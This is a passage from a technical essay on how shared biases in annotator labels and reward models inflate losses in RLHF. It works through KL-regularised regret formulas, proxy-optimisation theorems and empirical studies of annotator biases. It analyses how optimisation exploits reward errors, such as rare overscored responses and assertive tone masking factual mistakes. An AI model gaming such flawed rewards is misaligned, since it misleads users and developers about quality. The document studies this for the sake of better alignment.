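The cancellation is complete only if the source affects every component that uses the budget. Suppose there are 100 components, a = 1, and the source inflates some of the weights by 0.1:

| Inflated weights | Loss |
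|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.125 |

If a source inflates each affected weight by the same amount, the loss is largest when it affects half the weights. This maximum loss is db²/(8a), which grows only linearly with d.

The budget also has to stay fixed. If annotators overvalue every topic and a developer responds by raising the limit to 400 words, the shared error becomes an error in the target for total length, and it now causes a loss.

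### One control for every component

Developers often can't adjust the components one at a time. Suppose they can choose only how long an assistant reasons before it answers, and more time increases accuracy, thoroughness, caution and many other qualities together. To keep the algebra simple, assume each one-step increase in reasoning time raises every component by one unit.

Let k be the curvature that comes from the control itself, for example because users become increasingly impatient with delays, and let a be the curvature of each component's own value. The total curvature along the control is k + ad. If the weight errors add up to S, the objective overstates the value of one more step by S, and the loss is

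L = S²/(2(k + ad))

When every weight error equals b, S is bd, so the loss is b²d²/(2(k + ad)). When the errors are independent with variance v, the expected value of S² is vd, so the expected loss is vd/(2(k + ad)). With k = 100, a = 1 and b² = v = 0.01:

| Components (d) | Loss from shared errors | Loss from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.0045 |
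| 10,000 | 49.5 | 0.0050 |

Going from 10 components to 100 multiplies the shared loss by 55, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by only 11. Growth changes from quadratic to linear around d = k/a, which is 100 here. Beyond that point, the components provide most of the resistance to moving the control too far, and each new component adds to both the resistance and the error.

The loss from independent errors levels off at v/(2a), so the shared loss is always d times the independent loss. If the errors are partly correlated, the ratio is the design effect, 1 + (d − 1) rho. A large ratio is therefore not evidence that the loss itself grows quadratically.

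### A penalty for departing from the starting model

RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the starting model. In the standard version, training maximises the expected score minus t times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, where t is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far a probability distribution p is from another distribution q. It is the sum of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) over all responses y, where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of y under p and q.

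The best model for a given score has a known formula, which Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, use in their analysis of preference data. The probability of response y is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(score(y)/t)

where π₀ is the starting model. Let π* be the model that results from the true score. If the score used in training contains an error ε(y), the trained model π̂ gives each response a probability proportional to π*(y) × exp(ε(y)/t).

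The regret is the true objective's value at π* minus its value at π̂, with the penalty included in both. The formula for π* makes it possible to write the true score as t log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. Substituting this into the objective shows that the value of any model π is a constant minus t × KL(π‖π*). Therefore

Regret = t × KL(π̂‖π*)

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove this identity, writing η for 1/t.

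For a small error, the probability of response y changes by about π*(y) × (ε(y) − ε̄)/t, where ε̄ is the average error over responses from π*. The KL divergence between two nearby distributions is about half the sum of the squared changes, each divided by the original probability. That gives Var(ε)/(2t²), and multiplying by t gives

Regret ≈ Var(ε)/(2t)

The variance is over responses drawn from π* for a single prompt, and the overall regret is the average of the regret on each prompt. The formula is exact if the errors are normally distributed across those responses.

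Suppose two responses are equally likely under π*, the reward model scores one of them 0.2 points too high, and t is 0.5. The variance of the error is 0.01, so the formula gives a regret of 0.01. The trained model chooses the overscored response 60 per cent of the time, and its exact regret is 0.0098. If the reward model scored both responses 0.2 points too high, the error would have no variance and the trained model would be the same as π*. Han and colleagues make the same point about preference data, which can't be used to detect a constant added to every score for one prompt.

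Two other results are consistent with the approximation. If the error is never negative, the proof by Hong and colleagues bounds the regret by the average squared error over the trained model's responses, divided by 2t. Han and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the regret lies between two constant multiples of a quadratic expression in the model's parameter errors. The matrix in that expression is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the distribution of responses.

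The square also affects how many labels a developer needs. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the number needed for a small regret is proportional to 1 divided by the regret, whereas earlier analyses gave 1 divided by its square. Halving the regret therefore takes about twice as many labels, rather than four times as many. The result assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the labels reflect it, so it does not cover a bias that all the labels share.

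To apply the regret formula to d components, suppose the score is a weighted sum of d features of a response, such as its length, number of citations and number of confident phrases. If the weight errors are e₁ to e_d, a response with features f₁ to f_d has a score error of e₁f₁ + … + e_df_d. The variance of this error across responses is e′Ce, where C is the covariance matrix of the features. The loss matrix is therefore C/t.

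Let every weight error have mean zero and variance v, with correlation rho between any two. Let every feature have variance s², with correlation r between any two. The expected loss is

E[L] = vs²[d + rho × r × d(d − 1)]/(2t)

The multiplier compared with independent errors is 1 + rho × r × (d − 1). If either correlation is zero, the loss grows linearly with d. With rho = 0.3 and r = 0.2:

| Features (d) | Multiplier |
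|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 3.94 |
| 500 | 30.9 |

Both correlations are necessary because an error in how a feature is valued affects a response's score only if the response has that feature. Suppose a reward model overvalues length, citations and confident phrases. If these features vary independently, a long response may have few citations and little confidence, so only the error about length raises its score. If the features tend to occur together, all three errors raise the scores of the same responses, and training shifts the model towards those responses.

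A cross-term can also be negative and reduce the loss, as happens when the reward model overvalues two features that rarely occur in the same response. With many features, whether the loss grows quadratically depends on the product of the error covariance and the feature covariance, averaged over all pairs. A developer who measures only rho could therefore greatly overestimate the loss. With 50 features and rho = 0.3, the multiplier would be 15.7 if every pair of features were perfectly correlated, but 3.94 if the correlation r between features were 0.2.

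### Errors that point in random directions

The cases so far mostly involve utility that curves smoothly. If the true utility and the objective are both weighted sums, there may be no curvature, and the best outcome lies at the edge of what is possible. Gancarova and Todd (2018) study this case in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result*. They measure the error by the angle α between the true weights and the objective's weights, treated as vectors in d dimensions. They divide the loss by the range, the difference between the best and worst possible values of the true objective.

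If the possible outcomes form a ball, the loss is (1 − cos α)/2 of the range. Gancarova and Todd prove that the same formula holds on average for any closed and bounded set of outcomes, in any number of dimensions. The average loss is 0.8 per cent of the average range when α is 10 degrees, 6.7 per cent when it is 30 degrees and 25 per cent when it is 60 degrees. If random errors are typically a fifth as large as the weights, the average loss is about 1 per cent of the average range for both ten and ten thousand components.

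This fraction can stay constant while the absolute loss grows. If each new component adds a point to the range, the range grows in proportion to d, and so does the average loss. The theorem is about the average loss divided by the average range, which can differ from the average of the individual fractions. From experiments on two standard test problems, with 163 and 384 columns, Gancarova and Todd concluded that the formula should apply to the average of the fractions too.

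Some RLHF training resembles the ball. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If the features are normally distributed, the trained model achieves a fraction cos α of the largest possible gain in the true score, where the measure of α accounts for the covariance of the features.

The average result depends on a strong symmetry assumption that excludes a shared bias. Gancarova and Todd draw the true weights and the errors at random, with every direction equally likely. In their proof, they split the true weights into a part that points the same way as the objective and a remainder. The remainder is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its effect on the chosen outcome averages to zero. If annotators consistently overvalue length and confidence, the remainder tends to point the same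 way, so its effect does not average out.

The errors in the theorem have a rho of zero in the notation used for components. With 100 components, on average only 1 per cent of a random error's squared size lies in the direction in which all the components rise together, whereas all of a shared bias could lie in that direction. Gancarova and Todd also point out that their random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, while people who combine several goals normally give each a positive weight. They still think the theorem supports the hope that wrong weights usually do little harm.

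The worst-case loss is much larger than the average loss. Gancarova and Todd give a bound for a set of outcomes that fits inside a ball of radius 1 and contains a smaller ball with the same centre. If the smaller ball has radius 0.2 and the angle is 10 degrees, the loss can be 60 per cent of the range. This happens when the set has a long, flat edge along which the objective is constant, and the system chooses the end with the lowest true utility.

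### Where the small-error formula fails

The formula can overestimate or underestimate the loss when errors are large. It overestimates the loss when its result exceeds the value at stake, which is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. In the document length example, the shared source had a variance of 0.0005, so it contributed 0.00025d² to the expected loss. If each of the d parts is worth one point and a reader can close the document, at most d points are at stake. The formula reaches that limit at 4,000 parts, so quadratic growth must end before then.

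The penalty in RLHF can also limit regret. In the example of two equally likely responses with t = 0.5, suppose the reward model scores one of them 10 points too high. The formula gives a regret of 25, but even if the trained model always chooses that response, the regret is only about 0.35.

When a rare response has a very large error, the formula can instead underestimate the regret. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under π*, the reward model scores it 20 points too high, every other score is correct, and t is 1. The variance of the error is only 0.0004, so the formula gives a regret of 0.0002. But the error multiplies the odds of that response by exp(20), or about 485 million. The trained model then gives that response nearly every time, and the actual regret is about 13.8.

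Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but still much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, and Hong and colleagues warn that their own guarantees have the same limitation. A small average error on a test set is therefore weak evidence of a small loss when training can find responses that the test set doesn't contain.

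Leaving out a component can also cause an unlimited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on an outcome, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. Their theorem that true utility can fall without limit requires compactness, which means roughly that for any level of utility, the feasible outcomes that reach it form a closed and bounded set. It also requires the lowest possible level of an omitted attribute to be low enough.

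In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. In Neth's example, outcomes have two valuable features, x and y, and are feasible if neither feature is negative and 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. True utility is x + y, but the objective includes only x. Optimising it leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25, while the best possible utility is about 6.64. This is a decline from a starting point of 3 of each feature, but a slight improvement from 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation makes things worse than they were at the start.

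The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, even though optimising an incomplete objective can clearly do harm when utility has one. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If it holds, optimisation eventually makes things worse than they are now. Actual Balance is easier to check for a real objective because it compares outcomes with the present situation instead of requiring utility to fall without limit. But like the original theorem, this result describes only the long run and doesn't give the speed of the decline.

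An objective that includes every component can still lead to bad outcomes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that increase with every attribute people care about but make the wrong trade-offs between them. Any outcome where no attribute can rise without another falling, however bad, can result from strongly optimising some objective of this kind. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices all satisfaction to serve more meals.

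Cross and colleagues also consider objectives that agree with human values almost everywhere. They show that when the possible outcomes form a continuous range, there is always an objective that passes a test of close agreement and still leads to the worst outcome. Their proof adds a thin spike to the objective at that outcome, much like the one-in-a-million response above.

These theorems show that such objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show training is likely to produce them. The trade-offs in the restaurant example can be arbitrarily wrong, so the result doesn't contradict the small-error formula. The spike is a more serious problem for the formula because a developer could measure a tiny average error and still be far outside the range where the formula works. Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to limit how strongly a system optimises,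 for example by having it choose at random from a top fraction of its options.

### A checklist

1. List what the system can change: each component separately, the division of a fixed budget, one common control, or the probabilities of whole responses.
2. Decide whether the shared source causes target errors or weight errors, because diminishing returns to the total make the first kind quadratic and limit the second.
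3. Estimate the loss matrix M and the loadings, including their signs. Calculate n′Mn for several values of d, and expect quadratic growth only if it rises in proportion to d.
4. For a fixed budget, subtract the average weight error before estimating the loss.
5. For training with a KL penalty, measure the correlations between features across responses as well as rho.
6. Compare the result with the value at stake, and don't rely on it if a component is missing or if rare responses could have very large errors.

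## Looking for shared causes among annotators and the questions they are asked

Whether the loss grows quadratically depends partly on the loadings of the shared source. Few researchers have tried to estimate these loadings for annotators or elicitation formats. Most relevant studies are about other questions, such as whether human labels are reliable, so a developer has to judge how strongly each result supports a shared cause.

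### Three grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence, evidence of existence, shows that something other than response quality biases judgements of at least one component. For example, annotators might miss more factual errors when they are tired. The error correlation could still be zero, because tiredness might not affect judgements of any other component.

Evidence of breadth shows that the same influence biases several components. If tired annotators also overlook repetition and missing caveats, tiredness has at least three non-zero loadings, and both the number and the signs of these loadings matter.

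An experimenter could measure how much more or less harm two errors do together than separately by comparing four versions of an assistant: one with an error in component A, one with an error in component B, one with both errors and one with neither. The cross-term is the loss from both errors minus the losses from A alone and B alone, all measured relative to the version with neither. In the earlier example of worked examples and background, the loss was 1.5 points with one unit too much of each and 0.5 with one unit too much of either alone, so the cross-term is 0.5.

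Researchers have found many biases, including a few that affect several components. No published study of annotators or question formats appears to have measured the loss from the resulting cross-terms.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early controlled study of one possible shared cause, the tone of a response. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. In the first experiment, these workers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error. A separate group scored each response overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

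The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency with information in the request lowered it much less. An objective trained on such scores may therefore give accuracy too little weight, but only if users care about accuracy more than the scores imply.

The second experiment used 1,500 new responses. For most of them, the models had hidden instructions to write cautiously and uncertainly, authoritatively and persuasively, in simple language, or in complex language. The rest had no such instruction. Because a change of tone could also change the true number of errors, the researchers labelled a subset of 300 responses themselves. The table shows the error rate they found minus the rate the crowd found, in percentage points, excluding refusals. A higher number means the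 crowd missed more errors.

| Error type | Cautious tone | No instruction | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 5.4 | 16.1 | 22.3 |
| Inconsistency with the request | 6.0 | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| Repetition | 1.9 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Self-contradiction | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Irrelevance | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Wrong format | −4.8 | −3.2 | −2.0 |

The researchers found factual errors in 12.5 per cent of the cautious responses and 24.6 per cent of the assertive ones. The crowd annotators marked errors in 7.1 and 2.2 per cent, respectively. Their labels therefore wrongly make the assertive responses look more accurate than the cautious ones, and a reward model trained on those labels could learn that assertive answers are more accurate.

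Hosking and colleagues conclude that an assertive tone makes annotators less likely to notice factual errors, inconsistency and repetition, but has no significant effect on their judgements of contradiction, relevance or formatting. This is evidence that one cause can affect several kinds of error, and that its loadings on them differ. If the loadings are proportional to the changes between the cautious and assertive columns, and the loss depends on the total of the six errors, the shared cause produces 3.6 times the loss that independent errors of the same sizes would. If all six loadings were equal, it would produce 6 times the loss.

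The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Judging by the percentages, the researchers labelled only about 50 to 60 responses for each tone, so a single response can change a rate by nearly two points. The true rates of repetition seem to be based on about two cautious responses and six assertive ones. Treating the two sets of labels as independent samples gives the change in missed errors a standard error of about 8 points for facts, 8 for inconsistency and 5 for repetition. Only the change for facts, about 17 points, is more than twice its standard error.

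Complex language may make some errors more common and others less common. From the simple to the complex responses, missed repetition rose by 10.8 points, while missed factual errors fell by 5.6 and missed inconsistency by 4.8, so the changes nearly cancel when added together. They are uncertain, but they give developers a reason not to assume that a bias towards sophisticated prose pushes every error in the same direction.

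Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received similar quality scores. They call this preliminary because the models differed in more than their training method. The finding suggests that training can pass a preference for confidence on to an assistant, but it does not measure the combined harm of the resulting errors.

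### One impression, several scores

To check whether workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. A summary of the wrong article is irrelevant, but its facts are no less accurate. Workers gave these mismatched responses lower scores more than 97 per cent of the time, and marked them as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting stayed about the same, as they should have.

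However, the workers also marked the mismatched responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly formed a bad impression of the whole response and then expected to find other faults, a tendency known as the halo effect.

The test is also evidence of breadth, because one irrelevant difference changed workers' judgements of two components. The cause is less certain, since workers normally missed most factual errors and may have found real ones by reading the odd-looking responses more closely. Independent labels for the mismatched responses would show whether the errors that workers marked were real.

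The layout of a form can also make scores more similar. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) found that workers' scores on five criteria were closer to one another when they rated all five at once than when they rated each separately.

An appendix to the study by Hosking and colleagues reports a possible priming effect, in which an earlier question influences a later answer. The workers who checked responses for errors also gave overall scores. For almost every error type, these scores correlated more strongly with the error marks than did the scores from workers who had never seen the list of error types. If the list caused this, adding a checklist to a form would change the apparent weights of many components at once.

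Annotators' individual mistakes could also explain this result. Someone who wrongly believes that a response contains a factual error will both mark the error and lower the score, but another worker's score won't reflect that mistake. The correlation would therefore be higher when both judgements come from the same people, even if the checklist had no influence. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with error labels from a third group.

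### Differences between annotator pools

The most direct evidence about rho would come from having many annotator pools label the same responses on several components. Existing datasets mostly allow a weaker comparison, between demographic groups within one pool.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people. In one task, they rated how polite a statement would be in an email from a colleague. In another, they rated how offensive a statement would be as a comment on Reddit. Both sets of ratings differed significantly by gender, age and education.

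These results show that the make-up of a pool can affect two components, but a significant effect on each does not show that both effects go in the same direction. If older annotators found emails less polite and comments more offensive than younger ones do, a pool with too many older people would be too strict on both components. If they found emails less polite but comments less offensive, the same pool would be too strict on politeness and too lenient on offensiveness, and the effect on the loss could be very different.

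Estimating rho requires comparing many groups, because with only two, any difference on one component has a perfect positive or negative correlation with any difference on another.

Averaging safety labels across annotators can hide differences between groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether a language model's labels preserve the signal that a group of annotators shares. It applies the test to DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of conversations, whose annotators fall into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna all failed among Latinx annotators.

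A developer who replaced the annotators with one of those three models could therefore shift the safety component away from one group's views, even though the model matched the pool as a whole. This is evidence that a group can differ from the models on one component, but it doesn't show whether the same group would also differ from them on brevity, candour or tone.

Demographic differences may not have the same direction in every task. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that language models tended to agree with different demographic groups in different datasets, though within a dataset, different models usually agreed with the same group. The study suggests that the data, the task or the annotator pool may explain this. Its evidence is indirect, because it measures agreement between models and people rather than differences between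 people. Still, a demographic influence with fixed loadings would probably produce a steadier pattern.

Annotator pools can clearly differ on individual components, but it is an open question whether they differ on many in a consistent direction. This matters because the expected total loss grows only linearly with the number of components when the loadings have random signs. If a pool is too strict about politeness, too lenient about safety and about right on length, recruiting a more representative pool could still improve the objective, but the benefit need not grow with the square of the number of components.

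### A hypothesis about working conditions

Stress can change from hour to hour, unlike an annotator's age or education. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose illustrative figures for a shift in preference labels appeared earlier, propose that sustained stress alters annotators' emotions, attention and self-control, as well as which responses they prefer. People who work for the same contractor often have similar hours, rules and exposure to disturbing material, so their preferences could shift together.

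Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that annotators under strain might prefer responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user without reservation, mirror the user's emotions and wait longer before turning to advice or outside help. They also expect models trained on these annotators' labels to offer more emotional support and fewer formulaic refusals when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. If they are right, one condition would affect the components for warmth, advice and safety.

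The stress could affect preference data in two ways. Workers might move between content moderation and comparing responses, carrying the effects of one task into the other, in which case their preferences should shift with their previous assignments. Or the prompts in the preference work might themselves describe abuse, violence or self-harm, in which case preferences should shift within a session as the share of distressing prompts rises.

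There is public evidence of severe strain in content moderation, including repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and limited mental health support. Much less is known about the people who compare responses for RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that no one has directly measured the correlation among these annotators. Their paper is a proposal with an audit plan and does not yet provide evidence that the correlation exists.

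This explanation makes testable predictions. The most direct is that annotators' preference for unconditional validation rises with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records that companies usually keep private. Outsiders can use public models to test other predictions, such as that the expected style is strongest in responses to prompts about trauma or loneliness and almost absent from answers to neutral questions.

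Tests of public models can't identify the cause on their own, because a company may have deliberately trained its model to be warm or changed the model's behaviour after RLHF. Data on individual annotators would be more informative. The hypothesis would lose support if annotators' preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the guidelines, or if they showed no drift within a session. Even a clear association with exposure to distressing content might have another explanation, since annotators who see more of it may also be doing different tasks.

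### Ratings and comparisons

Changing the question is easier than changing annotators' working conditions. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two common ways to collect feedback. In one, annotators rated each response from 1 to 7. In the other, they chose the better of two responses or called them equal. To compare the two formats on the same pairs, the researchers counted the response with the higher rating as the preferred one. The comparison covered 500 pairs annotated by humans and 42,000 annotated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model.

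| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same response preferred in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in only one format | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6 per cent of the human pairs and 42 per cent of the model's. Unrelated formats with the same overall rates of ties and preferences would match about 33 and 38 per cent of the time by chance.

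Outright reversals account for only 14.2 per cent of the human pairs, and most of the other mismatches involve a tie in one format. Some mismatches may not come from the format at all, since people also disagree when they answer the same question. In the comparison format, one annotator matched the majority view of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one side gave a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table match 63.1 per cent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first sets a single annotator against a majority, but much of the apparent format effect could be ordinary disagreement.

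Bansal and colleagues also found that mismatches were more common when the two responses were close in quality, as we would expect from random disagreement. Averaging over more annotators would reduce this random part of the error, but not a consistent difference between what people reward in ratings and what they reward in comparisons.

A second experiment offers better evidence of a consistent difference. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. A small language model then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Evaluators judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much higher the win rate was when a reward model picked the response than when one was picked at random.

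| Training data | Gain when people compare responses | Gain when people rate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looks nearly 6 points better than training on ratings if the evaluators also make comparisons, and slightly worse if they give ratings. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the evaluation. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that a developer who uses the same format for training and evaluation may overestimate how much an assistant has improved.

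This is evidence that a format bias exists and can survive training, but not that it affects many components, because the annotators gave only one overall judgement of each response. The paper's explanations also conflict, so they don't establish which components changed. According to its abstract, people gave higher ratings to denser responses but favoured accuracy in comparisons. In an example in the main text, the people making comparisons preferred the denser response, while those giving ratings marked it down. Length does not seem to be the explanation, because the responses that won comparisons were about as long on average as those that lost.

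To test properly whether people's ratings conflict with their choices, researchers need enough repeated judgements to separate disagreement between people from a difference between the two formats. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides a promising dataset of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons of responses to open-ended prompts, with 25 people rating each response. Averaging 25 independent judgements reduces the standard deviation of the random error to a fifth of that for a single judgement, which would make a consistent difference between the formats easier to see.

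### Order and pre-filled answers

The order of responses can influence a judgement, but it is less likely to be a shared cause of errors. If a developer randomises the order, a preference for the first response has no consistent connection with length, tone or accuracy, so it makes the labels noisier without favouring any component. The preference is a bigger problem if, for example, the interface always places the newer model's response first and that model also writes longer, more confident answers.

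Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed. They dropped all ties before training the reward model on comparisons, which removed pairs whose result depended on order but left less training data. Ties made up 47.1 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's results, compared with 30.9 per cent of people's. Some of the model's ties were genuine, so 47.1 per cent is an upper bound on the share of pairs affected by order.

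An interface can also suggest an answer. In pre-annotation, an AI system fills in a label and a person confirms or corrects it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people and ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

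In a randomized experiment, half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work led people to make fewer corrections and accept more false suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions.

The kind of mistake mattered much more. People caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of mistakes that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

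The order of the suggestions also had little effect. For some participants, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for others they were all wrong. Beck and colleagues expected this early experience to affect how much they trusted the remaining seven, but found no meaningful difference.

Attitudes to AI were a better predictor. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those more favourable towards AI missed more errors and were less accurate. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people might explain the result. But a developer who recruits mainly AI enthusiasts could end up with annotators who are too willing to accept an AI system's suggestions.

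The study is evidence that shared causes exist, since the effort required and perhaps the annotator's attitude affected the labels. All participants saw suggestions, so the study can't show how they would have performed without them. The task also had only one component, the accuracy of a figure.

If a model pre-filled an entire rubric, it could introduce errors across many components. Suppose its scores are half a point too high on each of 20 components. If annotators leave seven in ten scores unchanged and fully correct the rest, the average score on every component remains 0.35 points too high. The errors on all 20 components would share a source, even though the annotators had added none of their own. Agreement among the annotators could also be falsely reassuring, since annotators who see the same suggestions may agree more without being more accurate, as Beck and colleagues note.

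### Biases reported by a data collector

Experiments isolate one influence at a time, but anyone who collects preferences from the public has to deal with many at once. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where anyone can enter a prompt and compare answers from two models, whose names appear only after the user gives feedback. From its launch in October 2024 to February 2026, the site collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, mostly in French.

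They warn that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that contain more emojis, even when the information is no better. Voters may also prefer answers that agree with them, have attractive formatting or arrive quickly. Some may not read both answers before voting. Voters may also show prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer affects their overall judgement too much.

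Several of these biases could affect more than one component. Prefix bias, for example, might reduce the apparent value of anything that usually comes near the end, such as caveats, sources and alternative suggestions, because a voter who stops reading early will miss all of them. But Termignon and colleagues base their list of biases on other research and the design of the site, and do not measure the biases in their own votes. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to test, but it is not evidence of any grade.

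The make-up of the voter pool is also unknown, because the site doesn't require an account or collect information about age, education or occupation. Participants are volunteers, and many use the site at school or university. In 2026, more than 1.5 million students were expected to use it through PIX, a French platform for digital skills. If such an influx changed the votes about length and tone together, that would be useful evidence about a shared source. But without information about the voters, it would be hard to tell whether the change came from the pool, the prompts or the models.

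### Bias or preference?

A preference for a style is not necessarily an error. Some people enjoy a conversational answer, and a confident one can be easier to follow. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that bias towards a style is hard to separate from genuine preference, and that many of the effects they list reflect ordinary human judgement rather than annotation mistakes. If an assistant's users want longer answers, it is correct for the objective to favour them.

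The same cause can produce an error in one component and reflect a real preference in another. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone made people less likely to notice false statements. That is an error in judging accuracy, because a statement's truth doesn't depend on its tone. The same people may also have liked the assertive tone for its own sake, which could be a real preference about style. A developer could try to correct the accuracy labels without making every answer sound hesitant.

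Several tests can help to tell the two apart:

| Test | Result if it is a preference | Result if it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people which claims in an answer are false | They still want the same style | They no longer favour the confident answer |
| Change the order or the elicitation format | The choice stays the same | The choice may change |
| Vary the style but keep the content fixed | Only judgements of style change | Judgements of accuracy change too |
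| Let people use the answers for a real task | They remain satisfied | They do worse or regret their choice |

Failing one of these tests is stronger evidence than passing it. If people reverse their preference when the order changes, they do not have a stable preference for the content. But someone who always mistakes confidence for accuracy will make the same choice in either order, so researchers need an independent check wherever the facts allow one. For qualities such as warmth, the best standard may be what users want after they have had time to reflect and have seen how the answer worked out.

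Annotators' genuine preferences may differ from those of the intended users. Students who compare answers for fun might prefer a lively tone, but a doctor looking up a dose might not. The students' labels would then be a poor guide to what the doctor needs, even though no student had made a mistake. To find such errors, a developer has to compare the annotators with the intended users, as well as check the labels against the facts.

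A shift in the labels can also be part preference and part error. In the earlier example of a document with 100 parts, a shared source contributed 2.5 points to the expected loss. If half of its effect on each target length reflected what readers want, the error would be half as large and would contribute about 0.63 points. A developer who removed the whole effect would gain nothing, because the targets would then be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction.

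## Looking for shared causes in the reward model

Even if a developer's labels have no shared bias, the reward model can add one, because it computes every score from the same internal summary of a response. It may also learn to rely on surface features that usually accompany good answers, and it starts out as a copy of a language model that already has biases.

### One network behind many scores

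Some reward models give a separate score for each attribute, such as correctness, coherence or verbosity. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, h. Each attribute has its own list of weights, qᵢ, and its score is qᵢ′h, the sum of each weight times the matching number. Another list of weights gives a single overall score. If a change of tone shifts h by Δh without making the response better or worse, it adds an error of qᵢ′Δh to the score for attribute i, which is the loading in the one-source model.

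Suppose a reward model has 20 outputs, one for each safety rule, and one of the numbers in h measures how cautious a response sounds. Responses that obey the rules usually sound cautious, so even training on correct labels does little to stop the model from using this number. Each output might then add 0.05 points to any cautious-sounding response. An auditor who checked one rule would probably dismiss such a small error. But if the developer adds up the 20 scores, a cautious tone adds a full point, even to a response that breaks the rules.

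With a KL penalty of strength 1 and half of all responses sounding cautious, the regret is about 0.125. If each output instead overvalued a different, unrelated feature by 0.05 points, the regret would be about 0.006.

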